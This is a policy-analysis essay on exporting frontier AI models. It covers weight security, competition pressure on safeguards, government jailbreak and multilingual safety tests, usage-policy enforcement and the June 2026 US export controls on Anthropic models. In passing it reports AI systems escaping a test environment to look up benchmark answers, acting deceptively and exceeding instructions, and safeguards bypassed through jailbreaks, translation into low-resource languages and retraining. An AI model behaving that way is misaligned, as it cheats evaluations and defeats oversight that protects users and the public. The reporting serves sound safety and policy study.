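Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, but chips have to decrypt them to compute. McKinley proposes protecting leading models with confidential computing, which keeps the decrypted weights inside a sealed hardware enclave. The hardware first sends the developer a cryptographic proof of the code it is running, and the developer releases the key only if it has approved that code. Irregular, a security company that studied the method with Anthropic, calls it promising for protecting weights. It could help a great deal abroad because the developer could refuse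 to release any more keys if the host seized the site.

The protection is weakest against someone who can take the hardware apart. Thiergart and colleagues point out that vendors don't claim their commercial designs can withstand physical attacks, and that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor. The US government has approved Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that are each allowed. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends encryption across a whole rack of chips, according to VentureBeat. That should help against someone who taps the cables between the chips, but a host government with years of access to the building could try many other attacks.

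### Sealed sites

RAND's 2026 design goes further by dividing the site into strictly separated parts. One-way links let data pass in only one direction, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. These protections require limiting connectivity, keeping software fixed, and allowing few people inside. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that serves millions of people and updates its models every few months.

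The draft SL5 standard would restrict training even more. It would keep the systems that handle the weights in a single building and require staff to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this may make training across several sites infeasible. That would be a problem for the Emirates, where officials are considering splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites to protect it from Iranian attacks.

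Sealing a site can also make it harder for the developer to detect misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic said it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, its version for US national security agencies, which runs on classified clouds. Those users all have US security clearances, which a foreign ministry's staff would not have. A sealed site in the Gulf could therefore protect the weights from thieves while hiding dangerous requests from the developer.

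Developers can avoid the problem by serving foreign users from the United States. Virginia is about 11,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds to make the round trip. Few people would notice that delay in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. Some governments will insist on local servers anyway, to keep their data at home or to make sure nobody can cut them off. A developer could run an older model on those servers, since its theft would do less harm, and keep its newest weights out of the country.

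## Whether competition for foreign users weakens developers' safeguards

Protecting a model's weights from thieves does little good if the developer offers the model with weak safeguards. Developers might weaken safeguards to win customers abroad, who may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, costs less or runs on their own servers.

The contest for users differs from the race to build the strongest model, although many of the same companies take part in both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how the race does harm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Each developer has a "safety range", the level of AI ability it can handle safely, and safety research extends that range. A race leaves developers less time for this research before they reach the next level of ability.

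A company can win users in Kenya with a cheap, year-old model. It doesn't need to rush its research, but it may be tempted to remove filters, skip monitoring or publish the weights. Sales abroad help pay for the next training run, so competition for users is connected to the race to build stronger models. Still, evidence that developers are rushing to build stronger models doesn't show that they are weakening safeguards to please foreign customers.

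That second claim has three premises:

1. Safeguards cost sales.
2. Foreign buyers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards.
3. Developers respond by weakening their own.

The second premise has the best support. Chinese models already account for more than half of use on OpenRouter, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market. Buyers who switch also give up less performance than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may be wider for general use. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation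 (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team in their model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

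score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it is the share of its payoff that a team loses by being beaten. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

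Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s × (1 − e), because it gets the loser's payoff only if the leader's AI works. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if:

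s − d > s × (1 − e), which is the same as s > d/e

The leader can choose a safety level of d/e, up to 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, that level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the loser would lose everything (e = 1), the level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

More competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing teams' capabilities also adds to the danger. Two teams that knew nobody's capability, including their own, would each choose a safety level of 0.5, for a 50% chance of disaster. AI developers can see from public rankings how close their rivals are, so the version with known capabilities fits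 them better.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar ideas on people and found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. They also took their opponents' earlier choices into account. The experiment supports the idea that people take more risks when they are losing. But its rules made unsafe development faster, so it can't show whether weaker safeguards win customers in the real market.

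### Where a market differs from the race

In the model, only one developer can win the race to build the first powerful AI, but several can share a market. If a Chinese developer wins a contract with Indonesia's health ministry, an American one can still sell to the country's banks and bid again in three years. Losing one contract therefore corresponds to a small e. A developer with a lead of 0.2 could choose complete safety whenever e was 0.2 or less.

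Safety can also attract customers, which the racing model doesn't allow for. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed. With some probability, customers find out that a developer has ignored precautions and refuse to adopt its product. Suppose that cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival. It would then get 60% of the market instead of 50%, so before counting what it saves on precautions, cutting corners pays only if:

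60% × (1 − chance of being found out) > 50%

The chance of being found out has to be below about 17%. Public tests raise that chance, but the penalty in practice seems much milder than losing the whole market. Chinese models have gained users even though American tests have repeatedly found their safeguards weak.

Customers may care more about some safeguards than others. A bank has good reason to pay for an assistant that criminals can't trick into sending them money. The bank gains much less if the model refuses to help strangers with biological weapons, so developers have a weaker commercial incentive to provide that safeguard.

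The racing model also assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster, which gives even a reckless team some reason for caution. In the market, people other than the developer bear most of the harm from misuse, so safeguards against it could be weaker than the formula predicts, even where e is small. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how safe exported models will be.

### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

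OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that allow them to weaken their safeguards in response to a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly said the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk.

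These clauses, like the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models less advanced than the best open model, concern risk rather than lost sales. They also apply to any rival, American or foreign.

A Chinese open-weight release could trigger the provisions that let developers relax safeguards in response to a competitor. On a strict reading, OpenAI could relax safeguards only on models no more dangerous than the one already available, and its newest model would keep full protection. A looser reading would let a developer justify weaker safeguards by citing almost any careless competitor. The requirement to announce an adjustment gives outsiders a chance to object.

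The clause may also change. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says the company will keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence suggested that the company's coming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute OpenAI needs. OpenAI adopted the monitoring even though Chinese developers were already undercutting its prices.

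The clauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic expected pressure from less careful rivals and wanted room to respond. They are much weaker evidence that foreign competition has made either company lower a safeguard.

### Open weights as a way to win users

Competition weakens a developer's safeguards if it leads the developer to publish a model's weights to gain users abroad. Even if the model refuses the same requests as before, the developer can no longer apply its filters and monitoring to downloaded copies.

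The best evidence for this version of the argument comes from China's developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most of them publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variations on Alibaba's Qwen models and shared them on Hugging Face.

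Chinese developers probably have other reasons for this openness besides winning foreign users. They are short of chips, and customers who download a model run it on their own. The developers also compete with one another at home, where a popular open model brings attention and recruits. But Luong treats global adoption as central to the strategy, so competition for foreign users is probably at least part of the reason.

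American developers have used a similar argument. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack created in the United States. President Trump had signed his order to promote American AI stacks two weeks earlier. Both men wanted foreign users to choose American technology. To help achieve that, OpenAI gave up control over how people use the models.

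Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained versions of a gpt-oss model to misbehave and found that an attacker could remove the model's refusals without making it less capable. They also compared these versions with other companies' open models to see how much danger the release would add. This relative standard, also used in the framework clauses, limits what one release can add, but the limit rises every time a competitor publishes a more dangerous model.

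### US government tests of Chinese models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports the newest test of this kind. The testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to write working attacks. K3 earned 32% of the available points, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

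The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. K3 got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The study doesn't show whether an American model would have refused, because the testers switched off the American developers' outer filters to measure the models' full abilities.

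CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from two weeks earlier, compares safeguards more directly. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 in June. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working attack but stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

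The comparison favored the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested them as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no filters added. This realistically shows what a user of each kind of model can do, but it doesn't separate the effect of Chinese training from the effect of open release, since an American open-weight model would also have lacked those filters. The results also understate what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not try to remove its refusals by retraining it.

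CAISI's first big comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec, a news site for government contractors. After a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US think tank CNAS (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards "consistently weak".

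CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. In a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the DeepSeek results in calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to read CAISI's tests carefully, but they don't look like advertising. The GLM-5.2 report says the model resists jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models, and a British institute helped test K3.

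Competition for foreign users is a doubtful explanation for the results. CAISI used different requests in 2025 and 2026, so its numbers aren't directly comparable, but GLM-5.2 seems much harder to jailbreak than the DeepSeek models were. Chinese developers were competing harder for foreign users during that time, so if competition were weakening their safeguards, GLM-5.2 should have been easier to jailbreak. More likely, Chinese developers have always spent less on safeguards than the leading American ones, and their customers haven't penalized them for it.

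### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot deliberately made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

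It then measured the difference on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

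The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. The model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. This result fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is also relative. If DeepSeek's next model scores 95%, Moonshot could release one that scores 90% and still meet it.

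The method suits open-weight models because it reduces hacking ability itself. A user who removes the model's refusals would still have to train it further to restore that ability.

The cuts don't seem to have hurt Moonshot much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, written at the launch, Franzen (2026) expected the model to become the top-ranked open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. Most customers want a model that programs well and have no use for one that is skilled at breaking into Linux. The case therefore weakens the premise that safeguards reduce sales, at least for safeguards that ordinary users never notice. A filter that wrongly blocks a nurse's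 questions about drug doses could more easily drive customers away.

Moonshot's reasons for the cuts are less clear. A week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that search for security flaws. Moonshot must have changed the training data before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming. Moonshot had also been under scrutiny abroad. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

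Foreign competition might even have encouraged the cuts. A Chinese company that wants American and European customers has a reason to look responsible, especially after such accusations. Whatever the motive, one of the strongest competitors for foreign users chose to remove a dangerous ability that it could have advertised.

### OpenAI's canceled model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception. The model also tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

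This is evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay for safety when Chinese models were only months behind. But the case is a weak test of the argument about sales, because the safety problem also made the product worse. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its accounts doesn't want one that lies or opens applications without permission. Refusing to help hackers is different, since some paying customers would prefer the model without that safeguard.

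The delay was also easier for OpenAI because it had other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models a week before the cancellation. A developer that was losing customers to a Chinese rival might have decided differently. Because GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better at working without human help, its cancellation probably affected OpenAI's competition with Anthropic and Google more than its competition for users in poorer countries, where price often matters more.

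*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI describes a pause in training and testing its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It wants developers to agree on limits that none of them would pass without first showing that their safeguards were adequate. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements of this kind in 2013 as a way out of the race.

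Such an agreement might be hard to keep if developers could cheat in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down because they all face the same risk of disaster. A longer gap between building a model and releasing it lets a company gain a larger lead before its rivals notice, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Safeguards on models already in use are easier to check, because anyone with an account or a copy of the weights can test them. An agreement on minimum safeguards against hacking and biological misuse could therefore be easier to enforce than a limit on training. Chinese developers would need to take part, since foreign buyers could otherwise switch to an open model that never passed the checks.

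## How usage policies and safety behavior carry over to models used abroad

A model with strong safeguards in California may have weaker ones in Jakarta. A different company may run it there, the customer may have negotiated different terms, or the safeguards may work less well in Indonesian. Developers guard against misuse through usage policies, the contract terms that limit what customers may do, and through safety behavior, which is how the model and the filters around it respond to a request, including by refusing it.

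Usage policies and safety behavior each cover cases that the other misses. If an intelligence agency asks a model to translate a recorded phone call, the model can't check whether a judge approved the recording, so only a usage policy can rule the work out. But a policy helps only if someone finds out that a customer has broken it, whereas a model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if nobody at the company sees the request.

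### Three routes to a user abroad

The developer can run the model itself, let a local company or government run it, or publish the weights.

| Route | Who can see misuse | Who can suspend a user | What remains if someone changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts | The developer, unless it has agreed not to keep records | The developer | Everything, because customers can change only what the developer allows |
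| A local or state partner hosts | The partner, and the developer if the contract gives it reports | The partner, though the developer may be able to end the contract | The contract, plus any safeguards that the partner can't alter |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, if users run their own copies | The license, and gaps in what the model has learned |

IFP, the think tank where Burga works, wants Washington to favor American-run cloud services over chip sales in countries that aren't close allies, partly because the provider can keep records of its customers and cut them off. Some customers want the provider to keep fewer records. OpenAI offers to process requests in Europe for companies that connect their software to its models, without storing the requests or the answers. A filter could still stop a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators couldn't search a month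 of past requests for a customer who had split a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps.

A partner that hosts the model takes over most of the supervision. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. A developer can demand reports or audits in the contract, and can refuse to supply its next model to a partner that hides misuse. A partner that can read the weights can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Sealed hardware could prevent that, but the partner might still switch off a filter that runs outside the sealed part.

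The International AI Safety Report describes the safeguards of open-weight models as especially easy to get around, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, and further training can remove the models' refusals altogether. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model can add filters and suspend customers, but a banned customer can run the same model elsewhere.

The licenses of open-weight models rarely add much protection. Meta's Llama license has one of the stricter usage policies, which bans military use among other things. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard license that allows almost any use, and added a short policy requiring users to obey the law. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba also chose Apache 2.0 for Qwen3, and DeepSeek released R1 under the equally permissive MIT license. Moonshot released its earlier Kimi K2 model under the MIT license with one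 added condition, which only requires very large businesses to display the model's name.

Even a strict license is hard to enforce. Researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, and Meta could do little more than object that they had broken its policy.

### Do safeguards hold in other languages?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that translating a request into a language with little training data, such as Swahili or Bengali, often got past a model's refusals. The pattern is less consistent in newer tests.

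*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The researchers collected ten answers to each request in each language from 61 combinations of model and settings, about 1.9 million answers in all. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers agreed with its verdict on at least 93% of a sample. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% for one version of Claude to 28.1% for one version of xAI's Grok. Many of the models were smaller, cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to the companies' best models.

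OpenAI's models often failed most often in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. But 22 of the 61 combinations, including all 16 that used Grok, failed most often in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the requests, but it misunderstood them just 2.2% of the time.

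To separate the possible reasons for a failure, they used this formula:

chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts that for the language. In the second, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is any further difficulty specific to that request in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

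Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. In English, δ, γ and τ are all 0 by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is still 0 in Swahili but γ is 0.5 and τ is 1, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. The researchers found many of the highest values of τ in requests about theft and weapons. A model can therefore have a good average in Swahili and still answer too many questions about weapons. Some of the extreme values came from badly translated requests, which is a reason to have native speakers check such tests.

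A low failure rate on one set of requests also doesn't show that a model can withstand a determined attacker. DeepSeek's model gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time in this study, but the company's models did badly in CAISI's jailbreak tests.

Government institutes have also run joint tests. Singapore's AI safety institute led one, first published in June 2025, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The partners translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are now old.

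Human reviewers judged whether each response was safe and relevant, and on average accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10% to 15% of the English score. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to jailbreaks only about half the time.

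In the same test, models often began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and an AI grader marked many of these responses as acceptable. The grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so testers can't check dozens of languages cheaply by leaving the grading to a model.

The institutes' next exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of private information. A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. The closed model did better in English than in other languages overall, but the open-weight one didn't. The pass rates understate how safe the agents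 were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it. Still, some agents carried out harmful requests, such as one to make up an identity to apply for a US Social Security number.

These exercises provide little evidence about the gravest risks. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or advanced hacking are mostly in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The forum adds that it is unclear whether safety failures in other languages come from the models, the filters or both. The source of the failures matters for exports because a developer can improve a filter for all its hosted users at once but can't retrain copies that people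 have already downloaded.

Testing in more languages takes people who know both the language and the science. US export controls may cover the test questions and limit which foreigners can see them. These controls are meant to contain dangerous knowledge, but they could prevent Kenyan experts from testing an American model in Kiswahili. IFP proposes that American export packages include tools that let governments test models on their own. A government could then at least check the less sensitive safeguards in its own languages before buying a model.

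### National versions of ChatGPT

Some governments want a model that follows local law and customs. In coordination with the US government, OpenAI offers them a customized ChatGPT and data centers in their own countries. It is testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (eWeek, February 2026) reported that the company was also working with G42 on a version for the UAE that would reflect the local dialect, culture and law.

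OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on localized versions of its models. No version may enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. In ChatGPT, localization may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why.

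These limits protect users better from hidden censorship than from censorship that is disclosed. Suppose a country bans criticism of its ruler and a student asks about a jailed journalist. The limits would allow ChatGPT to leave out the reason for the arrest if it told the student that the law required an omission. The student would know to look elsewhere but still wouldn't have the answer.

The promises about facts and omissions apply only where OpenAI offers a product directly to consumers. If G42 built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the ban on severe harms would still apply, but G42 would not obviously have to tell users about omissions. Outsiders could check a national version of ChatGPT by asking it and the ordinary version the same questions. Surveillance would be harder to detect, because a government could collect users' conversations without changing the answers.

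### Microsoft's cutoff of an Israeli military unit

The best-documented enforcement of a usage policy against a foreign government involves Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense. In May 2025, after employees protested over the war in Gaza, Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of staff and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit that use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

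The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records rather than the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other work for the ministry.

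By then, the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August report. They amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to sources quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The unit reportedly planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The policy delayed and inconvenienced the unit somewhat, but probably didn't end the surveillance.

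Microsoft also needed outside help to find the breach. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, likewise credits journalists rather than the company's internal checks. Microsoft ran these servers itself, so it at least had storage records to examine. It would not have had those records if the ministry had run the same software on its own servers.

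Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the inquiry ended in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to provide a channel where employees can report concerns anonymously. Review before signing could help most, because it is easier for a company to turn down a risky contract than to detect misuse in files it has agreed not to read.

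### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers

A usage policy can also exclude customers because of who owns them. Anthropic already barred users in China, but Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic explains in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It now refuses any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region. The Decoder reports that the rule also covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud.

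Anthropic tightened its terms to block sales to Chinese firms, even though some customers would go to competitors. An Anthropic executive put the cost at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The company also had a commercial reason for the change, because Chinese developers were among those who might copy its models.

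Ownership rules are hard to enforce. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude got access through fake accounts. A threshold based on shares also misses influence through loans, such as the money Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed. For customers who use Claude through another company's cloud, Anthropic may depend on that company to identify the owners.

### Whose rules should apply?

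Critics object that foreign usage policies put a company's judgment above a country's laws. An American company's terms may forbid a program that a parliament has approved, and the voters who can replace that parliament have no say over the company. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, described Microsoft's decision as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance.

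The objection is weaker where nearly all governments agree. Few could reasonably complain that a model refuses to help make nerve agents, which almost every country has outlawed. The objection is stronger for surveillance, political speech and military work, where laws differ even among democracies. Switching to an open-weight model gives a government more control over these choices, but also lets it or its contractors remove the safeguards that nearly all governments agree on.

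Defenders of usage policies can reply that governments need not accept the standard terms, and that large buyers can negotiate others. Israel did this in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon for cloud and AI services. In an email before the bid, a Google lawyer warned that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" on terms that favored the government. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found that special terms had replaced the companies' standard ones, and that the government could use any service in their catalogs as it wished. Google maintains that its ordinary terms of service and usage policy apply.

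A later investigation, carried by the Indian news site The Wire, reported that Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. It cited Israeli Finance Ministry documents obtained by The Guardian. If the report is right, the two companies could not have done what Microsoft did. The military unit reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, though it isn't known whether Nimbus would have covered them.

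The reply therefore answers the complaint about sovereignty by giving up much of the protection. A defense ministry may be able to remove the standard terms that a clinic in Nairobi has to accept, even though the ministry could do far more harm. The pressure in Israel also came from competition among American companies. Google and Amazon accepted terms that Microsoft's policy would have ruled out, and no offer from a Chinese supplier was needed for them to do so.

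The US government could require American companies to include the same minimum usage terms in all their contracts with foreign governments, so that buyers couldn't play the companies off against each other. But buyers would then have to accept a foreign state's policy as well as a company's, and some would see this as a greater threat to their independence. They already have reason to worry that the US government could interrupt their access, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed.

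## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. It lifted the block 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a new filter. This is the only publicly known case in which the department has used export law to get a safety measure added to a model.

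### From the letter to the models' return

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Fable 5, the version with broader filters, went to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that find and fix flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

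On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a license to give either model to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

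Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, although Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries earlier that month. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

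In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases it stops the method Amazon found. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

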